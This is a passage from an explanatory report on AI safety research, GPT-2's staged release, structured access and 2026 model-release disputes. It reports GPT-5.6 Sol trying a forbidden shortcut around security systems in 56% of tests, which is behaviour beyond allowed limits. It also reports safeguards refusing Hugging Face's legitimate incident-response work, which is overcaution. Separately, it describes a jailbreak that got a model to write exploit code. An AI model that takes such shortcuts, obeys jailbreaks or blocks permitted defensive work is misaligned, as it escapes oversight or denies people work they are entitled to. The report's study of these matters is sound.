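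Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) conducted a smaller study, *AI Safety for Everyone*, in which they read the papers themselves. They searched two academic databases up to November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of the 2,783 results. The table compares their count with those from ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* and from Strauss and colleagues, who looked only at research on generative AI.

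| Count | Papers searched | What counts as safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Misalignment, misuse, loss of control, catastrophic risk, interpretability | 2,182 papers; 6.4% of the total in 2025 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | Also robustness and all explainability | 2,874 papers, plus 609 that mix safety and ethics |
| ETO | English-language AI articles worldwide, 2018–2023 | Also undesired bias and testing in real use | About 45,000 articles; about 2% of AI research |
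| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Two databases to November 2023, plus references | Any paper with a stated need for safe AI | 383 papers |
| Strauss and colleagues | Five companies and six US universities, 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability, before and after release | 1,178 papers |

ETO has by far the broadest definition but reports a smaller share than Silva does for 2025. Its total covers all AI research, including many applied papers that would never go to a leading conference, and its data end just before the 2024 jump. Both counts grew fast, and ETO's rose 312% between 2018 and 2023.

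In its broad count, ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with American authors and 6,772 with Chinese authors for 2019 to 2024. Chinese output grew by 365% over that period and American output by 66%. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and Tsinghua University in Beijing produced the most articles. Most of these authors may have no connection with the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe.

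### Two communities

Roytburg and Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They built a network of authors with at least two relevant papers and linked those who had written one together. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships could connect 16.9% of the pairs of safety and ethics authors, compared with the 21.5% they would expect if the labels were random.

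The two fields are separate, but less so than the first figure suggests. More than half of the authors in the network (51%) had used keywords from both fields in their papers. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a small elite connects the two fields, because 58.0% of the shortest paths between them run through the best-connected 1% of authors. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so this concentration comes mostly from the way co-authorship networks form around a few prolific people, rather than from the divide between the fields.

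### Which harms come first

Some critics object to the movement's origins as well as its priorities. In *The TESCREAL bundle*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) connect it to overlapping ideologies that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these ideologies descend from the eugenics movement and inherit its ideas about ranking people by intelligence. This history, if accurate, may help explain whose concerns the movement's founders noticed, but it can't show whether an AI system could escape control or help someone make a weapon.

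Other critics argue that the movement diverts money, talent and attention from harms that people, especially marginalised groups, already suffer. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Silva reports that Ahmed and colleagues also argue that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it.

Silva's data support part of this criticism. Only 11.3% of safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts, and the safety share hardly changed as the field grew. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. The most telling evidence comes from several papers that found that toxicity filters, detoxification methods or alignment training disadvantage racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers presented these findings as ethics research, although the findings describe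 side effects of safety tools.

The same data give less support to the claim that safety displaces ethics. The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled between 2020 and 2025 and kept pace with the total, though by 2025 their share at the general and language conferences had fallen to 4.2%. Publication counts do not measure grants, jobs or politicians' time, where displacement may be more likely. Strauss and colleagues found that only universities now give attention to research on ethics and bias, while companies concentrate on alignment and on testing before release. They also found that just 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers deal with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion. They blame both commercial incentives and the movement's ideology, but their data cannot separate the two. Companies have reasons unrelated to the movement to avoid publishing evidence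 that their products discriminate.

Defenders of the movement's priorities answer that the severe risks were the neglected ones. Hinton told Rolling Stone in 2023 that he considered replacement by much smarter digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that other problems stop mattering once everyone is dead. Both arguments depend on extinction being likely enough to outweigh harm that is already occurring, which the critics dispute. The weaker claim that these risks were neglected does not depend on this, and publication counts support it. At the start of the decade, one paper in two hundred was about safety, and even in 2025 there was hardly any peer-reviewed literature on the gravest dangers. Silva presents the 28 papers as evidence against the field, but someone who fears those dangers would see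 the same number as a reason to fund more work on them.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want a broader field. They argue that tying AI safety to existential risk drives away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and turns people who doubt the extinction forecasts against safety measures in general. In the 383 papers they reviewed, the most common concern was noisy or unusual data, followed by the lack of ways to monitor AI systems. They see this work as a continuation of the engineering that made aircraft and medicines safer. Their search terms, variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", favoured this result, because a search for "robust" finds many papers about noise. Their review also ended before the growth of 2024.

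A broad definition also has a drawback, because if everything that makes AI work better counts as safety, the total can grow while nobody studies the severe risks. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported in 2024 that widening the term to cover bias and labour issues had drawn both criticism and praise from people in the field. Roytburg and Miller also report a complaint from the engineering side that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague to act on when training a model. They think the fields could help each other, for example by using interpretability methods to audit a model for bias.

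### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

The most damaging criticism of the technical work came from inside the movement. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues asked whether higher scores on safety benchmarks reflect anything more than greater capability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement on extinction.

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" gave each of dozens of language models a single capability score, based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and measured how closely results on each safety benchmark followed that score. Many followed it closely, so a developer could train a larger model, see its safety score rise and announce progress on safety without having done any safety research. The paper calls this safetywashing. It recommends that safety researchers concentrate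 on properties that do not improve automatically as models become more capable.

A property that correlates closely with capability can still be valuable. A more capable model may give fewer false answers, which benefits its users. The criticism is about where to direct research effort, because a problem that shrinks with every new model has less need of specialists. It also applies to one generation of models, and the correlation may not hold in the next.

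Later work has answered the criticism only in part. Silva put general reliability in a separate category, citing *Safetywashing* as the reason, and the number of safety papers still grew, so general improvements in reliability cannot account for that growth. Much of the newer research also concerns resistance to deliberate attack, which a model does not automatically gain by becoming better at mathematics. But Silva did not examine whether the individual benchmarks track capability, and that question remains open for nearly all safety papers, since 93.8% of them rely on automated metrics.

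Roytburg and Miller propose benchmarks that a model could pass only by both resisting attacks and treating groups of people fairly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that almost all leading developers report scores on capability benchmarks, but few report scores on benchmarks for responsible AI, a category in which the report includes safety, fairness and related concerns.

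## Withholding research: GPT-2 and the search for publication norms

Researchers who fear severe harm from AI have to decide whether and how to release their own results, because a paper or model that helps colleagues can also help someone with bad intentions. A publication norm is a research community's shared expectation about what its members publish, when, and in how much detail. In machine learning the norm favoured publishing, and few people challenged it on safety grounds until OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in February 2019.

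### Nine months of GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The text came from 8 million web pages, chosen because Reddit users had shared links to them that other users upvoted. Given an opening, GPT-2 could continue it for several paragraphs. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It also made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

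OpenAI published a paper, code for generating text and a much smaller version of GPT-2. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. The company knew that some researchers could reproduce its work, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

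OpenAI at first gave no timetable but promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it decided to release the larger versions in stages and meanwhile shared the largest ones privately with research partners. Synced (2019) reported that the last stage followed on 5 November. The credibility scores in the table come from partners at Cornell University, who asked people to rate text from three of the four versions.

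| Release in 2019 | Weights | What else OpenAI published | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Paper, code for generating text | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | Technical report, model-sharing agreement | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Detector for GPT-2's output, notes on the model's biases | 6.91 |

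Four university groups had access to the full model before its public release. The Cornell group studied how easily machine-written text deceives people. In one experiment, which OpenAI described in August, 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the result reflects human selection as well as the model's output.

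To study possible use by extremists, a group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. The resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology, which showed that misuse was possible but not that anyone had attempted it. Researchers at the University of Oregon looked for biases in the model, and researchers at the University of Texas at Austin tested whether its output was still detectable after fine-tuning.

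OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but had estimated that a working filter would need at least 99.9% accuracy. To see why, suppose that one article in a hundred is machine-written and that a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. Out of 10,000 articles, it flags 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so more than four-fifths of its alarms are false. At 99.9% accuracy, only about one alarm in eleven would be false.

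OpenAI also looked for misuse of GPT-2 and found no strong evidence of any. According to its technical report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), some people on online forums talked about misusing the model, but they showed little understanding of machine learning, and the talk had declined by May. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see every threat. The staged release also limited its search, since for most of the nine months the public had only the weaker versions.

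The company gave several reasons for releasing the full model. Other developers had published larger ones since August, the weights would help people build detectors, and the gain in credibility over the 774-million-parameter version was small. But if a developer compares each version only with the one before it, every step can look harmless while the total change is large. Between May and November the credibility score rose by 0.84 points, and the final step accounted for only 0.19 of that.

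### The objections, then and now

Many researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. According to The Next Web, the company had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, so a wave of alarming stories appeared on the same day. Packt Hub collected some of the angry replies. Anima Anandkumar, a prominent machine-learning researcher, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, thought the work was good but that withholding the model inflated its importance.

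Zachary Lipton's *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019) made the case at greater length. Lipton considered GPT-2 a normal step on a path the whole field was already following. Any of dozens of laboratories might have taken that step within a month or two, so he believed withholding the model achieved nothing. He thought OpenAI's staff might be sincerely worried, though, and had shared the worry since 2015, when he trained networks to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers.

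Howard (2019), who had helped develop the methods behind models like GPT-2, agreed in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that the algorithm was hardly new, but thought that specialists were missing the point. He had warned about misuse of language models for some time, and people paid attention only when OpenAI showed what one could do. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the model more firmly, arguing that research could not progress sustainably unless developers considered misuse before a release.

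Later events support Howard's view of the technology's importance, but they also support some of the complaint about publicity. In *Release Strategies*, OpenAI attributed the forum discussions of misuse to media coverage of its own announcement, which suggests that warning about a danger can draw attention to it.

EFF was more concerned about the damage to research. It objected that journalists had used the full model before independent scientists could, and that OpenAI had published a list of general risks instead of a proper assessment. Outsiders who wanted to study those risks or find ways to reduce them did not have the model. EFF asked OpenAI to give academics full access and warned that if one respected laboratory withheld its work, others would start to find this acceptable.

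OpenAI's partnerships only partly answered the first of these complaints, because the company chose the partners and most academics had to wait nine months for the full model, though they could work with smaller versions in the meantime. EFF's warning about other laboratories seems more justified in hindsight. OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through an API, and its competitors later kept many of their best models closed too. Withholding GPT-2 may have made that easier to defend, but the companies also had commercial reasons, so the precedent may have mattered little.

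The objection that others would soon copy the model is the easiest to check. Howard estimated that training it would take a month on 80 graphics processors and cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could do it with about $20,000 of equipment. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large.

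Most of these groups did not publish their full-sized models straight away. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the largest versions of their text generator Grover, and AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own model. Connor Leahy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model by himself and planned to release it, then changed his mind after talking to people about it. In *Addendum* he conceded that his version was weaker than the original but thought releasing it would undermine his message. A year later he co-founded EleutherAI, which became known for publishing its models in full.

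This restraint ended in late August, when Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduates of Brown University, published a full-sized replica. *OpenGPT-2* (2019) describes the replica and puts its computing cost at about $50,000, close to Howard's estimate. Withholding had kept models of this size off the internet for about six months. Lipton was right that it could not last, although it lasted longer than he expected, and OpenAI had never claimed that it would do more than buy time. The delay produced better evidence about the model and a detector too inaccurate to rely on, which fell well short of a defence.

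### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Both sides in the dispute drew arguments from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program is expected to tell the maker privately and wait for a repair before publishing. A flaw that attackers exploit before a repair exists is called a zero-day. Howard did not want zero-days to become acceptable in AI, and he saw a benefit in giving people time to prepare. EFF thought the comparison was useless, because no software maker could repair society's vulnerability to fake news, and no fixed waiting period would reduce the danger.

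Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe turned this disagreement into a general theory in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They asked whether publishing research does more to help people misuse a technology or to help others protect against misuse. The answer depends on several conditions that can differ between fields. For software flaws, they often favour disclosure, but Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers could not assume the same about their own work.

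Their first condition is whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway. If they would, publication gives them little and may still inform defenders. The answer can differ between attackers, as it did for GPT-2. A government with a propaganda budget, which Howard thought the most likely abuser, could have paid for its own copy. The forum users whom OpenAI observed could not have trained one, so the finished weights would have helped them far more. A related condition is whether attackers can use the knowledge once they have it, and a paper alone would have done little for the same forum users.

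Defenders need a remedy that works. A programmer who learns of a flaw in code can usually correct it. OpenAI, however, spent nine months working on detecting synthetic text, with help from several universities, and still recommended combining its detector with human judgment and information about where a text came from.

The remedy also has to reach the people at risk. A software company can send a correction to millions of computers overnight, but there is no comparable way to correct the judgment of millions of readers. OpenAI itself pointed out that forgers could download its detector too and adjust their text until it passed. In some AI research, as in software security, a fix can reach everyone. If researchers find a way to get harmful answers out of a hosted chatbot, its developer can change the system for every user at once, so it makes sense to publish after the repair. This doesn't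 work for a model that people have already downloaded, because there is no central copy to repair.

Howard's argument for release also depends on the balance between attackers and defenders. He expected a large community of people with access to the model to be better at identifying and answering propaganda than a few well-funded groups. Withholding the model would delay malicious use but leave fewer people able to build defences or understand what the technology could do. He made no recommendation because both outcomes seemed bad to him.

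### Effects in the long run

Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly concerned with the misuse of a given piece of research. Nick Bostrom had taken a longer view in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He concluded that greater openness probably benefits society in the short run, because more people can use and improve existing technology. The many uses researchers found for BERT fit this premise well.

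Bostrom worried about the period around the arrival of very advanced AI. If developers share their code and scientific advances, their competitors stay close behind. If a developer with a narrow lead then adopted a safety method that caused delay or made its system perform worse, a less careful rival would overtake it. Bostrom therefore judged each kind of openness separately. He thought that sharing safety techniques and being open about goals were probably good in the long run as well, but that sharing source code and scientific results might not be.

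GPT-2 supports one step of this argument and leaves another in doubt. Openness about methods did shrink OpenAI's lead, since a paper and a small model were enough for several competitors to catch up within months. But the competitors did not abandon caution, since several of them copied the staged release. Little money depended on language models in 2019, however, and companies may behave differently when more does. The detector that helped forgers also shows that even openness about safety measures can do harm, at least when the danger comes from a human opponent.

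The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded to study the alignment of very advanced AI, had acted on similar fears before GPT-2 appeared. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, its director Nate Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, reversing the usual practice of publishing unless there is a reason not to. Soares worried that ideas for making AI easier to align might also make it more capable. He also wanted researchers to be able to pursue an idea without first working out whether it was safe to share.

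Under such a policy, outsiders cannot correct mistakes in work they never see or build on the parts that succeed. Two years later, MIRI reported that the research it had begun under this approach had made too little progress and that it was looking for other strategies. The secrecy may not have contributed to this, since alignment is hard and open research has not solved it either. But outsiders cannot judge what the policy protected or held back.

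### Why reasonable people disagree

Whittlestone and Ovadya noticed that people who appeared to disagree about values when arguing about GPT-2 often held different beliefs about facts. They sorted these beliefs into three groups.

People disagree about how much harm could come from publishing AI research and from restricting it. Misuse of published work could be catastrophic, but restricting publication can concentrate control over AI in a few rich companies and countries. OpenAI's announcement dealt mostly with misuse and EFF's reply mostly with concentrated control, which is one reason the two organizations seemed not to address each other's arguments.

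Sceptics doubt that withholding research works because they expect another group to develop and release the same thing, while supporters think even a short delay is useful if defenders can prepare. In the case of GPT-2, others replicated the model and OpenAI's detector was weak, which favoured the sceptics.

The case for withholding a model also depends on expectations about future ones. Someone who expects much more dangerous systems soon has reason to practise careful publication on a model that may not need it. OpenAI explicitly took this view. It described GPT-2 as a case study, and in November it completed the staged release partly to provide a full test of the process, even though larger models were already available. An observer who expected slow progress would have seen only the drawbacks. Far more capable language models followed within a few years, which supports this part of the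 case for practising.

Whittlestone and Ovadya also asked who should decide what a developer releases, when and to whom. Biologists have specialist bodies that classify microorganisms by risk, and computer security has organisations that handle reports of flaws, but AI had nothing comparable. They argued that an established procedure would make it harder for a company to use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping valuable work to itself.

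### What researchers said they wanted

The public argument over GPT-2 mostly involved people with strong opinions, but a survey from the same period reached a wider group. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire between 16 September and 13 October 2019, shortly before the full release of GPT-2.

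Asked to take into account the time researchers would spend, 59% of respondents agreed that research institutions should practise "pre-publication review" of work with some chance of adverse impacts (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). The questionnaire defined this as a discussion of the ethical implications that involves the lead and senior authors, lasts at least an hour and can affect what they publish. Researchers who knew more about AI safety, or who wanted it to have a higher priority, were more likely to agree.

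Another question concerned seven parts of a research project, from a general description of the methods to the trained model. Each person rated three of them on a six-point scale from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". The highest level was chosen by 84% for the general description but only 22% for the trained model. Support for compulsory sharing was also weaker for code and training data. Academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly.

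The figures show that few researchers in 2019 regarded releasing weights as a duty. Most thought sharing models should be encouraged, so the 78% who did not want it to be compulsory were not calling for secrecy. The 59% endorsed a serious conversation, which might well end in full publication, and the question had no neutral option. Each person rated three of the seven parts, so at most about 225 people rated trained models, which gives a margin of error of roughly five percentage points.

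Zhang and colleagues also found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia, and had fewer citations. Grace and colleagues' larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), found that 70% of researchers wanted AI safety research to be prioritised more, similar to the 68% in 2019. That question concerns research funding and attention, however, and someone can want more safety research while favouring the release of every model.

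In the 2019 survey, researchers gave scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies trust scores above 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, higher than those of any company or government. This hints at who might make release decisions, but these organisations had little say over what companies released.

### Panels, statements and checklists

The Partnership on AI, a group of companies, universities and civil-society organisations, tried to fill part of the gap. In spring 2019 it held a dinner with OpenAI at which participants acted as a review panel and considered how to publish hypothetical research. It then began a longer project on publication norms. Its final advice, *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), encouraged laboratories to consider harmful consequences earlier in a project, and conferences to set up a separate review for risky papers. Early review is useful because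 researchers who have finished a project have strong reasons to publish it, but it is harder because nobody can foresee all the uses of a general method.

The conferences had more power than the Partnership, since researchers need to have papers accepted to advance their careers. In 2020 NeurIPS became the first major machine-learning conference to require every paper to include a statement of broader impact, discussing the work's possible benefits and harms to society. Reviewers could also refer papers to ethics advisers, and the conference rejected four papers on ethical grounds that year, according to Zhang and colleagues.

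Supporters hoped the requirement would change how researchers chose their projects. Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) recommended that every conference adopt it, but warned that the statements could become an "ethics stamp" on poorly conceived research if authors wrote them only at the end. It also suggested that conferences keep a record of papers rejected as too risky, so that others could examine how they made these decisions.

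Researchers soon studied the statements. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), read a sample from the 2020 conference. The statements covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, among other topics, but varied widely in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all the accepted papers for *AI Ethics Statements* (2022). They concluded that authors needed clearer guidance and better incentives, and that the conference should have been more open about how it used the statements.

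Neither study could show whether the exercise had prevented any harm. A collection of published statements shows what authors were willing to write, but not which projects researchers dropped or changed because of the requirement. An author who describes a serious danger also risks giving a reviewer a reason to reject the paper, so the requirement may discourage authors from being candid.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that included questions about negative social impacts and reproducibility. Authors could answer that the question about impacts did not apply to their work. Later versions also asked whether authors had described safeguards for releasing models or datasets with a high risk of misuse, a question similar to the one OpenAI had faced with GPT-2. The checklist was easier to complete and its answers were easier to compare, but it showed less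 of an author's reasoning than a written statement.

Other conferences chose different rules. The International Conference on Learning Representations introduced a code of ethics for its 2021 meeting. ICML began to require impact statements in 2024, but it supplied a standard sentence for authors who saw no consequences worth highlighting. These rules cover only work submitted to a conference, so a company can put a model online with a blog post, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, without a conference's approval.

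## Controlled access to the most capable models

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) treats the API through which OpenAI offered GPT-3 from 2020 as an early example of structured access. Approved customers could use the model on OpenAI's terms but could not get what they needed to alter or copy it. By 2026 leading American companies were applying the idea to their most capable models, and for almost three weeks that summer the United States government decided who could use two of them.

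### How structured access works

Model weights are information that people can copy, but on the right computer they are also a tool. Shevlane argues that a developer can let people use the tool in limited ways without giving them the information, an approach he calls structured access. Withholding only part of the information works badly, because anyone who knows enough to do something useful with a model usually knows enough to misuse it. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive replies. People could use the chatbot only if they found a substitute for that code online. Shevlane does not count the GPT-2 release as structured access either, since the smaller versions were worse at harmless tasks too, and people who downloaded them could modify them freely.

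Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. A developer that does not want its model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from the training data, or it could leave the model unchanged and refuse customers who plan to use it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls keep users from getting around those limits. The developer guards the weights against theft, and it can cap the number of requests to prevent distillation, in which someone collects enough of the model's answers to train an imitation.

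OpenAI considered some uses of GPT-3 generally safe, such as picking keywords out of a passage. It banned others, such as spam, and decided case by case on sensitive ones, such as writing social media posts. It monitored customers and could block those who broke the rules. It also discouraged customers from building open-ended chatbots, though one that answered only mathematics questions would probably have been acceptable. The company could change these rules at will, and in 2022 it launched its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT.

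Companies have since added automatic filters and given some users more access than others. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check conversations for dangerous requests and block the answers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company also offers a single underlying model under two names. The general public gets Claude Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit its help in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that pass vetting can get Claude Mythos 5.2, and by default Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to check for misuse. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced its single level of special access for security professionals with three levels, which are open only to paying customers.

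### From test results to a release decision

A frontier safety framework is a company's written procedure for deciding what precautions a model's abilities require. The company first sets a threshold by describing an ability that would make severe harm possible, then tests each new model against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must add stronger safeguards and then judge whether they reduce the risk enough to release the model.

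OpenAI first published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework has a High level for cybersecurity and a Critical level above it. OpenAI rates a model High if it can build working attacks on well-defended systems from previously unknown flaws, or can give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. The Critical level depends largely on how much a model can do by itself. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

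GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further tests had settled whether the model had them.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data might have included some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws while taking it. Experts also had Astra target a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on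 both.

This evidence is narrower than the threshold's wording, which refers to many critical systems. OpenAI seems to have interpreted its own rule cautiously, as a company should if the rule is meant to prompt action before harm occurs.

To protect against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests using known ways of getting around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers monitor for misuse, and OpenAI places stricter limits on accounts it considers risky. To guard against the model taking unauthorised actions, OpenAI trained Astra to stay within its assigned task. Automatic monitors also check its reasoning and can stop its work.

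The company tested the second kind of protection by giving models very hard or impossible tasks and leaving open a forbidden shortcut through the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to take the shortcut in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The company ran these tests without the safeguards in customers' versions, so the results reflect the models' own tendencies.

OpenAI decided that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released Astra that month. It planned to give the advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Under the framework, OpenAI made different decisions for different functions of one model, which would have been impossible if it had released the model for download.

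The weakness of this procedure is that OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the tests, built the safeguards and judged whether they were good enough. The word "sufficiently" has no numerical definition. A refusal rate of 91.5% means that the model's own training failed to stop about one request in twelve. The classifiers should catch many of those, but OpenAI gave no figure for all the layers combined. The shortcut test imitated a failure the company already knew about, so it is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. The company did delay parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the protections, at some commercial cost, which suggests that the framework was more than a formality.

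### A head start for defenders

Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April 2026 and chose not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public at all. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws before other developers built models with the same abilities.

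The staged release of GPT-2 followed the same reasoning, but defenders now have a better remedy because they can repair the software. The maintainers of OpenBSD had already done so when Anthropic made its announcement. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. The figure is Anthropic's own and counts flaws found rather than flaws repaired.

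Some independent observers accepted the case for restriction. Simon Willison, a software developer and widely read blogger, wrote on the day of the announcement that the restriction sounded necessary to him (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Others pointed to the power it gave the companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but that Anthropic and OpenAI now also influenced which firms got the best tools.

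### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to its Glasswing partners. Three days later the American government used export control law to order the company to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, whether they were inside or outside the country and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

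The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found one that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new.

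In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter contained no details of the security concern. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It also warned that no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to withdraw it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a lenient standard, but because the letter gave no detailed reasons, outsiders have had little besides the company's account to judge by.

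On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fortune (2026) noted that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government knew who would be using it. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also block more harmless requests in ordinary programming.

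The episode showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from hundreds of millions of people within hours. Customers can therefore lose a tool overnight because of a dispute they have no part in. Fable 5 was not the only case, as the government had also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol until the company gave assurances about its safeguards.

Anthropic responded by working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work the attacker needs to do and how easily others can find the method. The jailbreak that led to the suspension would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were sound.

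### How safeguards hindered Hugging Face

Safeguards can also block people who are defending themselves. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, because a filter that blocks only clearly dangerous requests will miss more of the dangerous ones. The company calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Two weeks after Fable 5 returned, filters of this kind blocked requests from Hugging Face while it was responding to a break-in.

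Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the company's response after its automated monitoring flagged the intrusion. The security team had to examine more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct what had happened, list the passwords and keys that the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The team wanted to give this work to AI models because doing it by hand would usually have taken days.

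Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models through their APIs. To analyse the records, it had to submit large amounts of the attacker's actual commands and code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face said these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". According to Fortune (2026), the company later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused a large part of the work.

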